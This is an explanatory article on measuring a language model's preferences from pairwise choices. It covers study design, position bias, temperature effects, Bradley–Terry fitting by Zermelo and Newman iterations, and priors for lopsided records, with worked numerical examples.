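# Ranking a language model's preferences from pairwise choices: Bradley–Terry fitting, transitivity checks and Kendall's tau

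## What pairwise choices are and what a ranking of them claims

Pairwise comparison measures things by presenting them two at a time and recording which one a chooser picks. Psychologists have used it for about a century on weights, handwriting samples and political attitudes. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model to choose between two options, repeat this over many pairs, and use the picks to rank the options from best record to worst.

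*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied models' values by asking 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, drawing on 500 states such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) studied preferences between tasks by offering 20 models two tasks at a time and making each model carry out the one it picked. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied preferences between other systems' answers. It had a judge model pick the better answer for every pair of systems in a pool, then ranked the systems from those verdicts.

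The statistical methods are much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the impression a stimulus produces varies from one occasion to the next, so the distance between two stimuli can be estimated from how often one beats the other. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, working on chess tournaments in which not everybody had played everybody, gave each player a positive number. He called these numbers *Spielstärken*, or "playing strengths" (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*), and "strength" is still the usual word. In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith asked the more basic question of whether a judge's choices fit any order at all, and counted the loops in them. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it is now named after them.

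### Four items and 540 comparisons

An *item* is anything being compared, such as a value, a task, an outcome, a person or an answer. A *comparison* is one question put to the model about one pair of items, with one recorded response. The *win matrix* is a table of how many times the model chose each item over each other item.

Four items, A, B, C and D, make six pairs. In this invented example, a researcher asks the model about each pair 90 times, 540 comparisons in all, and gets the following win matrix. Each cell shows how often the model chose the row's item over the column's item.

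| | over A | over B | over C | over D | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60 | 72 | 80 | 212 |
| **B** | 30 | – | 60 | 72 | 162 |
| **C** | 18 | 30 | – | 60 | 108 |
| **D** | 10 | 18 | 30 | – | 58 |

Each item appears in 270 comparisons, so the totals give win rates of 78.5%, 60%, 40% and 21.5%. Some studies use win rates as their final ranking. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities a future update to them should improve, covering all 496 pairs of 32 qualities. Ranked by win rate, honesty came first, averaging 84.3%, and pride came last, averaging 9.7%.

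Totals can hide a cycle, though. If the A–B count changes to 90:0, B–C to 90:0 and A–C to 42:48, all four totals stay the same, but the model now picks A over B, B over C and, narrowly, C over A. The win matrix shows this cycle, so it is the record to keep rather than the column of totals.

The Bradley–Terry model assigns each item a positive number called its *strength*. Under the model, the probability of picking one item over another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two items' strengths.

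### Why ask about pairs

Models use number scales badly, which is a reason to collect pairwise choices even though asking for a score per item would be much less work. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) had models rate political texts from 1 to 9, and the ratings clustered on a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the campaign advertisements in one dataset either a 1 or an 8. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judge models rating answers from 1 to 10 mostly give scores between 7 and 9.

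Two items with the same score have no order, and ties are common on such bunched scales. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 distinct values. Across 7,000 pairs of answers, the scores tied 59.8% of the time. When GPT-5 saw both answers together and was asked which was better, with ties allowed, it declared a tie 3.9% of the time. On the pairs where the scores tied but a reference rating favoured one answer, the direct comparison was 78.5% accurate.

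There is good evidence against relying on pairwise choices. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) paired answers that followed their instructions equally well. Llama 3.3 70B gave both answers the same score 93.2% of the time when it scored them separately, but declared a tie only 3.2% of the time when it compared them, although ties were allowed. In another test, the researchers rewrote the losing answer, for example in a more assertive tone. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar result for two small GPT models. Their average scores for two sets of answers differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10, yet they kept picking winners in pairwise comparisons, and often changed the winner when a comparison was repeated.

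The size of the gap between the options helps reconcile these findings. GPT-5's accuracy in Landesberg's pairs rose from 66.3% where the reference gap was small to 94.1% where it was large, and Tripathi and colleagues removed the gap altogether. A pairwise question makes the model pick one option even when the two barely differ, so one pick is weak evidence and the researcher has to ask many times. Scoring itself may not cause the bunching, either. Licht and colleagues found that pairs did better than plain scores, but scores did as well as pairs or better when they averaged all the numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of taking the single number it printed.

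The other shortcut is to ask for the whole ranking at once. This can be much cheaper, because *n* items make *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs, which is 105 for 15 items and 1,225 for 50. In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025), one prompt that listed 15 items matched a reference ranking about as well as 105 pairwise questions did (rank correlations of 0.864 and 0.854) and cost 2 cents instead of 47. However, *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) describes list prompts as sensitive to input order and unstable in their output. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) measured this instability. Over 20 runs with five items, the average Kendall's tau between rankings, where 1 means identical orders, was 0.615 for list prompts and 0.854 for rankings built from pairs. With seven items the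 gap was smaller, at 0.689 against 0.766.

Asking for a ranked list in a single prompt may well be good enough when the list is short and the budget is small. But even a more stable list couldn't show whether the model has an order of preference at all, because a list is always an order. Scores also produce an order, apart from ties. Either way, the researcher gets a ranking even if the model's pairwise choices would have been inconsistent. Pairwise choices can fail to form a ranking, so when they do form one, it is evidence that the model has an order of preference.

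### When a ranking exists

Whether preferences can be ranked depends on two conditions. *Completeness* means that for any two items, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Where indifference occurs, the same rule must hold for "at least as good as". *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) states the standard result that if both conditions hold, every item can be given a number *u* such that *x* is at least as good as *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*).

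The proof is short for a finite set. Let each item's score be the number of items it is at least as good as, including itself. If *x* is at least as good as *y*, then by transitivity every item counted for *y* is also counted for *x*, so *x*'s score can't be lower. If *x* is strictly better, *x* itself is counted for *x* but not for *y*, so *x*'s score is higher. Because the preferences are complete, the scores never order two items that the chooser can't compare.

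The converse also holds. Wasson and colleagues imagine a model that must rank three military targets by the moral wrong of the collateral damage. One strike would make civilians watch soldiers die, one would destroy an ally's tanks, and one would ruin a religious site. Suppose the model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first. It may justify each judgement well, but three numbers can't be ordered in a cycle like this, so the model can't have been choosing by degree of wrongness on any single scale.

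With language models, completeness comes partly from the question format. Mazeika and colleagues ended each question with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B", which fills the win matrix except where a model declines to choose. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead measures completeness as the probability that the model's response is one of the options offered. Neither approach shows whether a 45:45 record means that the model is indifferent or that it has a firm preference under one wording and the opposite preference under another.

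Real choices also vary when the same question is repeated, while the definitions above assume a chooser that always gives the same answer. The simplest way to apply them is to treat the option chosen more often in each pair as the preferred one. In the example, the model usually picks A over B, C and D, B over C and D, and C over D. These six majority preferences are complete and transitive, and the only ranking that fits them is A, B, C, D. The ranking claims only that the model chose the higher option more often in each pair, since it still chose D over A in 10 comparisons out of 90.

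### Distances need more

The counting argument gives A, B, C and D the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, but 1,000, 3, 2 and 1 would do equally well. Mazeika and colleagues note that completeness and transitivity fix the numbers only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any relabelling that keeps the order. The order alone cannot determine whether A is further above B than B is above C.

One way to get distances between items is to use how lopsided the choices are. The language model picked A over B by 60 to 30 and A over D by 80 to 10, which suggests that D lies further from A than B does. The Bradley–Terry model turns this idea into a scale, but it relies on a strong assumption. Fang and colleagues point out that the win probabilities among *n* items are *n*(*n*−1)/2 separate numbers, and Bradley–Terry has to reproduce all of them from *n*−1. For four items that is six numbers from three, and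 for 50 items it is 1,225 from 49. If the true preferences form a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, no set of strengths will reproduce them.

Even where the assumption holds, the distances measure how reliably the model picks one item over another, not how much is at stake. A chooser that always takes $1,000 over $999 and over $1 has the same record in both comparisons.

The other way to measure distances is to ask about gambles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* notes that if a chooser's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory, any two scales that represent them differ only by a positive affine transformation, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Ratios of distances are then meaningful. This method requires different questions, and the model's answers have to meet further conditions.

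A scale of either kind still lacks a natural zero. A ranking of tasks puts one at the top even if the model would rather do none of them. *Social Priors* (2026), which borrows the task format of Wang and colleagues, also lets the model opt out and sets that option at zero, so a task can score below zero.

### What "preference" means here

Here, "preference" means a pattern in choices. It implies nothing about whether the model experiences anything, wants anything or would mind being refused. Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another, expressly to avoid the question of consciousness. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, mean only that the choices look as if preference orderings had generated them. They used the same mathematics to analyse models' answers to questions about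 jokes, moral dilemmas and which of two American cities has more people. The city answers give a ranking by population, which doesn't show which cities the model likes.

Yazan warns that readers may mistake a ranking of what a model would rather be for evidence of morally relevant desire. Wasson and colleagues make a similar point about moral judgement. A model that weighs values against each other must make choices that fit an order, but a process with no moral content could produce such choices too.

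### Three questions for any ranking

Anyone who presents a model's choices as a ranking has to establish whether the choices form an order, how certain that order is, and whether it holds when the researcher asks in a different way.

The evidence is mixed on whether a single ranking fits a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples of outcomes and found loops less than 1% of the time in the largest models. Wasson and colleagues tested five models on 12 sets of moral choices each, and only 36 of the 60 results fitted a single majority order.

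How certain we can be about the order of two items depends largely on how many times the researcher asks the model to choose between them. Suppose the model has a two-in-three chance of picking A over B each time, and its answers are independent. With 90 comparisons, the chance that B wins more often than A is well below one in a thousand. With nine comparisons, it is about one in seven. A ranking of 50 items contains 1,225 pairs that could be misordered in this way.

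Asking a question 900 times in the same words would establish only how the model answers that wording. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the two options, 26 of 30 sets of choices gave a different ranking or different violations of transitivity. Yazan's rankings were more stable. Of 384 tests of whether a quality's win rate changed with the framing, 26 showed a shift that remained significant after statistical correction. A larger change to the question can produce a very different ranking. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol that ranks the same 16 values twice, once from abstract questions about which of two values matters more and once from the actions a model picks in about 3,000 concrete dilemmas. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), which introduced the dilemmas, the two rankings correlated at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

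## Collecting the choices from a language model

To rank 50 items, a researcher has to choose the items, the wording of the question, the order of the options, their labels and the number of times to ask. Each decision can change the win matrix, and later analysis cannot measure the effect of anything that was held fixed.

### Items and the question

Chawla and colleagues prepared four sets of 50 items, selecting them to make the choices between items easier to interpret. Their moral dilemmas come from a survey about self-driving cars, and they kept only those that set one person against another, so the number of deaths could never decide the answer. For the set of cities, they skipped any city within 3,000 residents of the last one selected, because census estimates can't reliably order two cities that close in population.

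The same check isn't possible for values and outcomes, because nobody knows in advance which pairs will be close. Removing near-duplicates still helps, because a model's choices between them are nearly even, and order and wording have the most effect on such choices.

The wording of the question also determines what a high rank means. In the moral dilemmas, the model chooses which person the car should sacrifice, so the person with the most wins is the one the model protects least.

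### Orders, labels and wordings

Chawla and colleagues present each of the 1,225 pairs in a set to the model in both orders and in four wordings. Each combination of pair, order and wording is a condition, so collecting one answer per condition takes 9,800 queries, and collecting ten takes 98,000.

The four wordings covered every combination of two changes to the prompt. For jokes, the prompt either cast the model as a comedian or didn't, and it asked for the funnier joke in one of two phrasings.

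Models can be biased towards a letter as well as a position. The template of Mazeika and colleagues always labels the top option "Option A". On pairs where the models had no firm choice, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". With fixed labels, a bias towards the letter B can't be told apart from a bias towards the second position. Chawla and colleagues instead labelled the options with two letters drawn at random from the alphabet. If the labels stay with the positions, swapping the order of the options cancels either bias, so random letters are mainly useful for finding out which bias a model has.

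The evidence on wording can seem contradictory. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions and changed the labels. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the scales from the different versions correlated strongly with one another. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, asked six models which of two texts was better and tried three changes to the prompt, such as writing it in Chinese. For some pairs, the winner depended on the order of the texts. Each change raised or lowered the share of such pairs by an average of 24 to 30% relative to the original prompt.

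Both results can be true, because the correlation between wordings stays high across outcomes as different as a free kayak and an asteroid impact, even if a new wording reverses many of the close pairs. So a high correlation is a weak reason to use only one wording.

With a fixed number of requests, it makes sense to vary the order of the options and the wording before repeating the same prompt. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model named JEV on replications of political science studies. Sending 493 requests a second time, unchanged, gave the same winner in 98.6% of cases, but reversing the order of the options changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one replication and 8.5% in another. Repeating the questions in only one order would have made the choices look much more stable than they were.

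### Three ways to get a choice probability

The most direct method is to send the same prompt several times and count the answers. This requires a *temperature* above zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature 1, the model draws tokens with the probabilities it has computed, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Mazeika and colleagues took ten samples per prompt at temperature 1.

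The share of samples that favour an item estimates how often the model would choose it for a user with the same settings. The share includes the effect of any reasoning the model writes before answering. Ten samples give a coarse estimate. If the true probability is 50%, the answers will split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about one time in nine.

The share also depends on the temperature. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, give the formula for a choice between two options:

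p_T = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Here *p* is the probability at temperature 1 and *T* is the new temperature. A 60% choice becomes a 69% choice at temperature 0.5 and a 98% choice at 0.1, which is the temperature Li used. The favoured item stays the same, but the lopsidedness of the record changes enormously, and the Bradley–Terry model builds its distances from that lopsidedness. (The formula applies when the model answers at once with a single token. With reasoning in between, the effect of temperature is harder to predict.)

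The second method uses the model's token probabilities directly. A model computes a probability for every possible first token of its answer. A researcher can take the probabilities of "A" and "B" and divide each by their sum, which gives a choice probability from one query, without sampling error. Licht and colleagues did this with the options in both orders and averaged the results. The method requires access to the model's token scores, and Qian and colleagues note that closed models don't provide the scores their method needs.

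A first-token probability measures the model's immediate leaning, because the researcher reads it before the model has done any reasoning. If a model reasons before answering, the first token is part of the reasoning and may have nothing to do with the choice, so Chawla and colleagues took the choice from the end of the response. Reading the probability of "A" at that point doesn't solve the problem either, because it applies only to the reasoning the model wrote in that run, and the reasoning in another run might support B.

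Even without a reasoning stage, the first token can differ from the written answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found a mismatch in 51.4% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat on exam questions. The model's written answers were 41.0% accurate, and its first tokens were 34.9% accurate. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers generally more accurate. These models are old, and larger models showed smaller mismatches, so the gap may be much smaller now. Checking for it on a few hundred pairs takes little compute.

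The extra detail in first-token probabilities may not improve a ranking. Qian and colleagues had eight small open models compare summaries and fitted the Bradley–Terry model twice, once to the probabilities and once to the winners alone. For six of the eight models, the winners alone gave rankings closer to human ratings overall. When the researchers pooled all eight models, the probabilities did better, with a rank correlation of 0.494 against 0.473. A single small model's probabilities often seem to be a better guide to which option it favours than to how strongly it favours it.

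The third method is to take a single answer at temperature 0. This records only the answer that the model's most probable tokens lead to, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference both count as one win. Asking in both orders gives 2–0, 1–1 or 0–2, which is still a coarse measure of the strength of any one preference. It can be enough for a rough ranking, because in a complete design each of 50 items is compared with 49 others. Repeated sampling is the better default for studying what a model chooses in use, because it measures the answers the model actually gives.

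### Measuring position bias

Position bias is a tendency to choose the first option, or the second, regardless of content. The standard measure is the *flip rate*, which is found by asking about each pair in both orders and counting the pairs in which the chosen item changes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) defines the rate for multiple-choice tests and notes that it needs no correct answer. It can therefore be used for preferences too.

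The overall share of first-position choices is easier to compute, but it can hide large position effects that cancel out. Suppose a model picks the first option both times in 20% of pairs, the second option both times in another 20%, and the same item both times in the rest. It then chooses the first position half the time, yet 40% of its pairs flip. JEV showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Its flip rates were nearly equal in the two replications, but it leaned towards the second option by 3.6 percentage points in one and had almost no net lean in the other.

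Flip rates vary too much for a researcher to rely on a figure from another study. On 100 short poems, Li found that about 39% of pairs flipped for GPT-4.1 mini, with nearly the same figure in three separate runs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which older models chose between texts. Position decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. GPT-3.5 took the second text about nine times in ten in one run, while Llama 3.1 70B took the first text 92% of the time in another. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rarer in larger models, but still found them in the leading models of early 2025.

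Some flips would occur without any position bias. If a model chooses item A with probability *p* in either order, and its answers are independent, the flip rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) used that limit to interpret results from a panel of four judge models, whose verdicts flipped in 55.4% of pairs. Gemma flipped in 78.8% and Yi in 53.4%, so random variation in judging the content can't fully explain either rate.

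At the other extreme, a model that ignores the content and picks the first position with probability *q* flips with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Gemma's flip rate fits a *q* of about 0.88. The panel's other two judges, Llama and Qwen, flipped in fewer than half their pairs, which could come from noise, mild position bias or both. Repeating some questions in the same order separates the two, because noise also changes those answers but a steady position bias does not.

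### Why close pairs flip

A consistent bias towards one position can reverse a weak preference but not a strong one. In the four-item example, the model chose A over B with odds of 2 to 1 and A over D with odds of 8 to 1. Suppose these odds are free of position bias, and that appearing first multiplies an item's odds by three.

| | A's win rate without the push | A shown first | A shown second | Average of both orders |
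|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A against B** | 67% | 86% | 40% | 63% |
| **A against D** | 89% | 96% | 73% | 84% |

The majority choice between A and B flips when the order of the options is reversed, while A beats D in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4o. When it chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000.

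Li's poems provide stronger evidence because they cover a whole ranking. Each poem gained a point for every poem it beat in both orders, lost a point for every poem it lost to in both orders, and got zero for a flip. If the flips had fallen on pairs at random, a typical poem would have had about 39 in its 99 pairs. But the top poem scored 98, so it had 98 wins and only one flip, and the bottom poem scored −95, so it had at most four flips. The flips must have been concentrated among the poems in between.

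Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as a strategy that models have learned for expressing indifference. Their main evidence is that the fitted scale predicted held-out choices much better when they averaged the two orders. But averaging would also help if position bias were purely mechanical and didn't express anything. The dollar example fits both explanations. The difference hardly matters for building a ranking, since a pair whose winner changes with the order should count as roughly even either way.

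Averaging pulls win rates towards 50%, as the last column of the table shows. *Who Judges Matters* and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* both describe this effect. The distances between items will therefore be too small unless the fitted model includes a term for position. Dropping the pairs that flip is worse, because it removes the close pairs and makes the model look more decisive than it is.

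### Asking about only some of the pairs

A complete design covers every pair, and a sparse design covers only some of them. One dataset that Licht and colleagues used contains 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, which form about 6.1 million possible pairs. Human annotators compared 38,348 of those pairs, less than 1%, so each statement was compared with about 22 others on average. For 50 items, comparing each with 20 others takes 500 pairs instead of 1,225.

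The chosen pairs must link all the items. If a model compares A with B and C with D, but never compares an item from one pair with an item from the other, its answers can't be used to rank A against C. A good design includes many more links than the minimum. In the hearings data, it would take the removal of 17 statements to disconnect the network of comparisons.

Estimating strengths from the choices alone also requires that, for any division of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Otherwise, the gap between the groups could be arbitrarily large. Chawla and colleagues had this problem with the human votes on their moral dilemmas. Their 60 candidate items split into groups of 54 and 6 without wins in both directions, so they drew their 50 items from the larger group. With a language model, the researcher can choose which pairs to ask about but not which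 item wins, so they can check this condition only after collecting the choices.

A sparse design also leaves few triples that can be checked for loops. Fifty items make 19,600 triples, but if a researcher asks about 500 pairs at random, only about 7% of those triples will have all three pairs in the data.

Adaptive designs choose new pairs based on earlier answers. Mazeika and colleagues began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a scale to the answers. They then asked about a batch of new pairs whose outcomes were close together on that scale and had appeared in few comparisons, and fitted the scale again. For the same number of queries, the resulting scale predicted choices more accurately than one fitted to random pairs. The gain makes sense, since a researcher learns almost nothing from asking whether a model prefers $500,000 to $10.

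An adaptive design that favors close pairs can make the model look less consistent than it is over all pairs, if the researcher uses the same answers to test consistency. Suppose that 20% of all pairs are close and flip 40% of the time, while the others flip 5% of the time. The flip rate over all pairs is 12%. If 80% of the adaptive design's queries are close pairs, the flip rate in its data will be 33%. Counts of loops can rise for the same reason.

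The bias can also make the model look more transitive than it is. Mazeika and colleagues describe an optional last step that fills in unasked pairs with the fitted scale's confident predictions. Counting these predictions as choices would have this effect because they follow a single order by construction. A sensible precaution is to pick some complete triples at random before the first query, ask about all their pairs, and use only those answers for the transitivity tests.

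### What to record

A log of single queries contains everything needed to build a win matrix, plus details that the matrix loses. The example results table in Mercer's *Pairwise Comparison Tools for Large Language Model-Based Writing Evaluation*, a software package for R, is a good starting point. It has one row per comparison, with the two items in the order shown, the winner, the winner's position, the time, the provider and the model. A preference study needs a few more fields.

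| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Both items, in the order shown | Flip rates and averages over the two orders |
| Labels | Separating a taste for a letter from a taste for a position |
| Wording | Comparing rankings from different prompts |
| Model version, temperature and date | Repeating the study |
| How the researcher selected the pair | Keeping adaptive pairs out of consistency tests |
| Raw response, with any reasoning the model returns | Correcting parsing errors later |
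| Parsed choice | Building the win matrix |
| Kind of non-answer: refusal, stated tie, "it depends" or unreadable | Checking whether missing answers cluster on certain items |

Chawla and colleagues discarded every response that didn't match one of the two labels. This gives a clean win matrix, but it removes refusals on moral grounds along with formatting mistakes.

Discarding responses can also leave more usable answers in one order than in the other. Suppose a model picks A in all ten answers when A comes first, but gives only five usable answers when A comes second and picks A in two of them. A's raw win rate is 12 out of 15, or 80%. Averaging A's win rates from the two orders, as Chawla and colleagues do in one of their checks, gives 70%.

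## Fitting the Bradley–Terry model

To fit the Bradley–Terry model, a researcher looks for the strengths that reproduce the win matrix as closely as possible. If s_i is the strength of item i, the chance that the language model picks i over j is

P(i over j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

In the four-item example, strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for A, B, C and D reproduce every cell. A's chance of being picked over B is 8/(8 + 4), or 8/12, which matches the language model's 60 choices of A in 90 comparisons. Against C the chance is 8/10, matching 72 of 90, and against D it is 8/9, matching 80 of 90. Real choices won't fit this exactly.

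The same formula can be written with log-strengths, u_i = ln s_i:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two log-strengths, so the log-odds of picking i over j (the logarithm of the ratio of i's chance to j's) is u_i − u_j. A beats B with odds of 2 to 1, a log-odds of 0.693. A beats D with odds of 8 to 1, a log-odds of 2.079, three times as much. A, B, C and D are evenly spaced on the log scale, 0.693 apart.

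Strengths of 16, 8, 4 and 2 give the same chances as 8, 4, 2 and 1. A fit therefore determines only the ratios of strengths, or equivalently the differences between log-strengths, so software needs a convention to produce definite numbers. Fang and colleagues list two common ones: making the log-strengths add up to zero, or setting one chosen item's log-strength to zero. Under the first, A gets 1.040. If the researcher drops D from the list, A falls to 0.693, although none of the choices among A, B and C has changed. Similarly, log-strengths for honesty of 1.2 in one language model and 0.9 in another don't show that the first has a stronger preference for honesty, because each number only places honesty relative to the rest of the list.

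### The likelihood and the balance of wins

The *likelihood* is the probability of the recorded choices under a given set of strengths, and the usual estimate is the set that makes it largest. If w_ij is the number of times the language model picked i over j, the logarithm of the likelihood is

log-likelihood = sum over all i and j of w_ij × ln( s_i / (s_i + s_j) )

If all four strengths are equal, each of the 540 choices has probability 1/2, and the log-likelihood is 540 × ln(1/2) = −374.3. Strengths in the ratio 8:4:2:1 raise it to −293.3, the maximum. The formula assumes the choices are independent once the strengths are fixed, and the error bars depend heavily on this assumption.

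At the maximum, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero for every item, which means that each item's observed wins equal the wins predicted from the strengths. A's predicted total is 90 × (8/12 + 8/10 + 8/9) = 60 + 72 + 80 = 212, which matches its total in the win matrix.

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the fit depends only on each item's total wins, even if the pairwise results contain a loop. The fitted strengths also rank the items in the same order as the totals, because a stronger item has a better predicted chance against every opponent. So a researcher who has a complete, balanced design and wants only a ranking can use the win rates without fitting the model. One argument for relying on the totals is that, as Fang and colleagues note, the Bradley–Terry table has the highest entropy of all tables of win probabilities with given average scores, which roughly means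 that it adds the least structure beyond the totals.

The fit becomes much more useful when the design is uneven. Suppose the researcher asks only about A–B, B–C and C–D, and the first item wins 60 to 30 each time. B and C each win 90 of their 180 comparisons, even though the language model preferred B to C two times out of three, because B's other opponent was the strongest item and C's was the weakest. The fit adjusts for this and gives 8:4:2:1 again, from half the pairs. It also predicts that A would beat D, a pair the researcher never tested, in eight of nine comparisons. That prediction depends entirely on the assumption that all the choices follow one scale.

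### Computing the strengths

There is no general formula that gives the strengths in one step, so Zermelo's 1929 paper used repeated approximation. Rearranging the balance condition gives

new s_i = (wins of i) / (sum over opponents j of n_ij / (s_i + s_j))

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. Start with every strength at 1. Each item has 270 comparisons and each sum of two strengths is 2, so every denominator is 270/2 = 135. A's new strength is 212/135 = 1.570. The next step uses the new strengths to compute new denominators, and so on until the ratios stop changing.

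| | A | B | C | D | A's strength divided by D's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **After step 1** | 1.570 | 1.200 | 0.800 | 0.430 | 3.7 |
| **After step 2** | 1.836 | 1.221 | 0.692 | 0.334 | 5.5 |
| **Limit, rescaled so that D is 1** | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The method is reliable but can be slow. Newman (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons*, rearranges the same condition differently:

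new s_i = (sum over j of w_ij × s_j / (s_i + s_j)) / (sum over j of w_ji / (s_i + s_j))

Newman's method provably reaches the same strengths as Zermelo's, and Newman reports that it is over a hundred times faster in some cases. In the example, two rounds of Newman's method give strengths of about 8.0 : 4.1 : 2.0 : 1, while after two of Zermelo's steps A is only 5.5 times as strong as D. Fang and colleagues compared the two methods and gradient descent on simulated data, tennis matches, fights among vervet monkeys and pupils' algebra answers. Newman's method needed the fewest passes through the data on all four datasets.

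Han, Lu and Xu (2026) show in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that Newman's method has to update the strengths one after another, each time using the newest values. This detail is easy to miss when writing the code, and the method's speed depends on it. If the code updates all the strengths at once, the method may never converge. For example, if A beats B by 60 to 30, the formula sets A to twice B and B to half of A. Starting from 1 and 1, a simultaneous update gives 2 and 0.5, and the next gives 1 and 1 again, so the ratio of A to B alternates between 4 and 1 forever. If the code updates A first and then uses the new A to update B, it reaches the solution, 2 and 1, in the first round.

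With 50 items, either method is usually fast enough for a single fit. Speed matters more when a researcher refits the model to thousands of resampled datasets to get intervals. Any statistics package can also fit the model by ordinary logistic regression. Each comparison becomes one row, with +1 in the column for the item shown first, −1 in the column for the other item and 0 elsewhere. This format makes it easy to add further terms, such as one for position.

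### When no finite estimate exists

Suppose the language model had never picked D. Any positive strength gives D more than zero predicted wins, so none can match its zero observed wins. Zermelo's formula sets D's strength to 0 in the first step, which makes its log-strength minus infinity. An item that never loses causes the opposite problem, because raising its strength always improves the likelihood.

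The same happens when a whole group of items never loses to the rest. So however the items are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. According to Fang and colleagues, L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that a unique finite solution exists exactly when this condition holds.

A language model that follows a strict order with perfect consistency never picks anything over its top item, so its choices have no finite Bradley–Terry estimate. Choices collected at temperature 0 come close to this consistency. The fitting software may not raise an error. An iterative program that stops after a set number of steps will print some large number for the unbeaten item, and that number will depend on when the program stopped.

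The standard remedy is to add information that keeps the strengths finite. The simplest way is to add fictitious comparisons, such as half a win in each direction for every pair. Another is to put a normal prior on each log-strength. This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty proportional to the square of each log-strength from the log-likelihood, a method also called ridge regression. The table shows the results of three such choices for two items, one of which won every comparison.

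| | Estimated odds from a record of 10 to 0 | Estimated odds from a record of 90 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **No prior** | infinite | infinite |
| **Half a win added each way** | 21 to 1 | 181 to 1 |
| **One win added each way** | 11 to 1 | 91 to 1 |
| **Normal prior with standard deviation 1 on each log-strength** | 8.4 to 1 | 46 to 1 |

All three put the same item ahead, but the distance between the items comes largely from the prior. A paper that reports such distances should name the prior and repeat the fit with a different prior if its conclusions depend on the extremes of the scale.

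A prior can also change the order when some items have few comparisons. Suppose the example had a fifth item, E, which the language model compared only with D and picked all three times. Without a prior, E's strength is infinite, so it ranks above A. If we add half a win for each item in every pair the model was asked about, E's strength is 3.5/0.5 = 7 times D's and A's is 7.7 times D's, so A ranks first. This order seems much more sensible, because A's estimate rests on 270 comparisons and E's on only three.

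There is some theory about which prior to use. Fang and colleagues describe a 2017 comparison by J. T. Whelan, who proposed four properties that a prior for this model should have. The normal prior and a prior equivalent to fictitious data had all four, while several other common choices failed at least one. They also give the update for a gamma prior on the strengths, which changes Zermelo's formula very little:

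new s_i = (a − 1 + wins of i) / (b + sum over opponents j of n_ij / (s_i + s_j))

An item with no wins keeps a positive strength when *a* is above 1, and an unbeaten item's strength stays finite when *b* is above 0. Setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 0 gives Zermelo's formula.

Adding fictitious comparisons between every pair of items also produces finite scores when no real comparison links two groups of items. The fit looks normal, but the gap between the groups comes from the prior alone, so it's worth checking that the real comparisons link all the items before adding fictitious ones.

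### Lopsided choices make the fit sensitive

Nearly one-sided records have finite estimates, but a single changed answer can shift them a lot. Changing one answer in an 88:2 record to make it 89:1 roughly doubles the odds, from 44 to 89. The same change in a 60:30 record makes it 61:29 and raises the odds only from 2.0 to 2.1.

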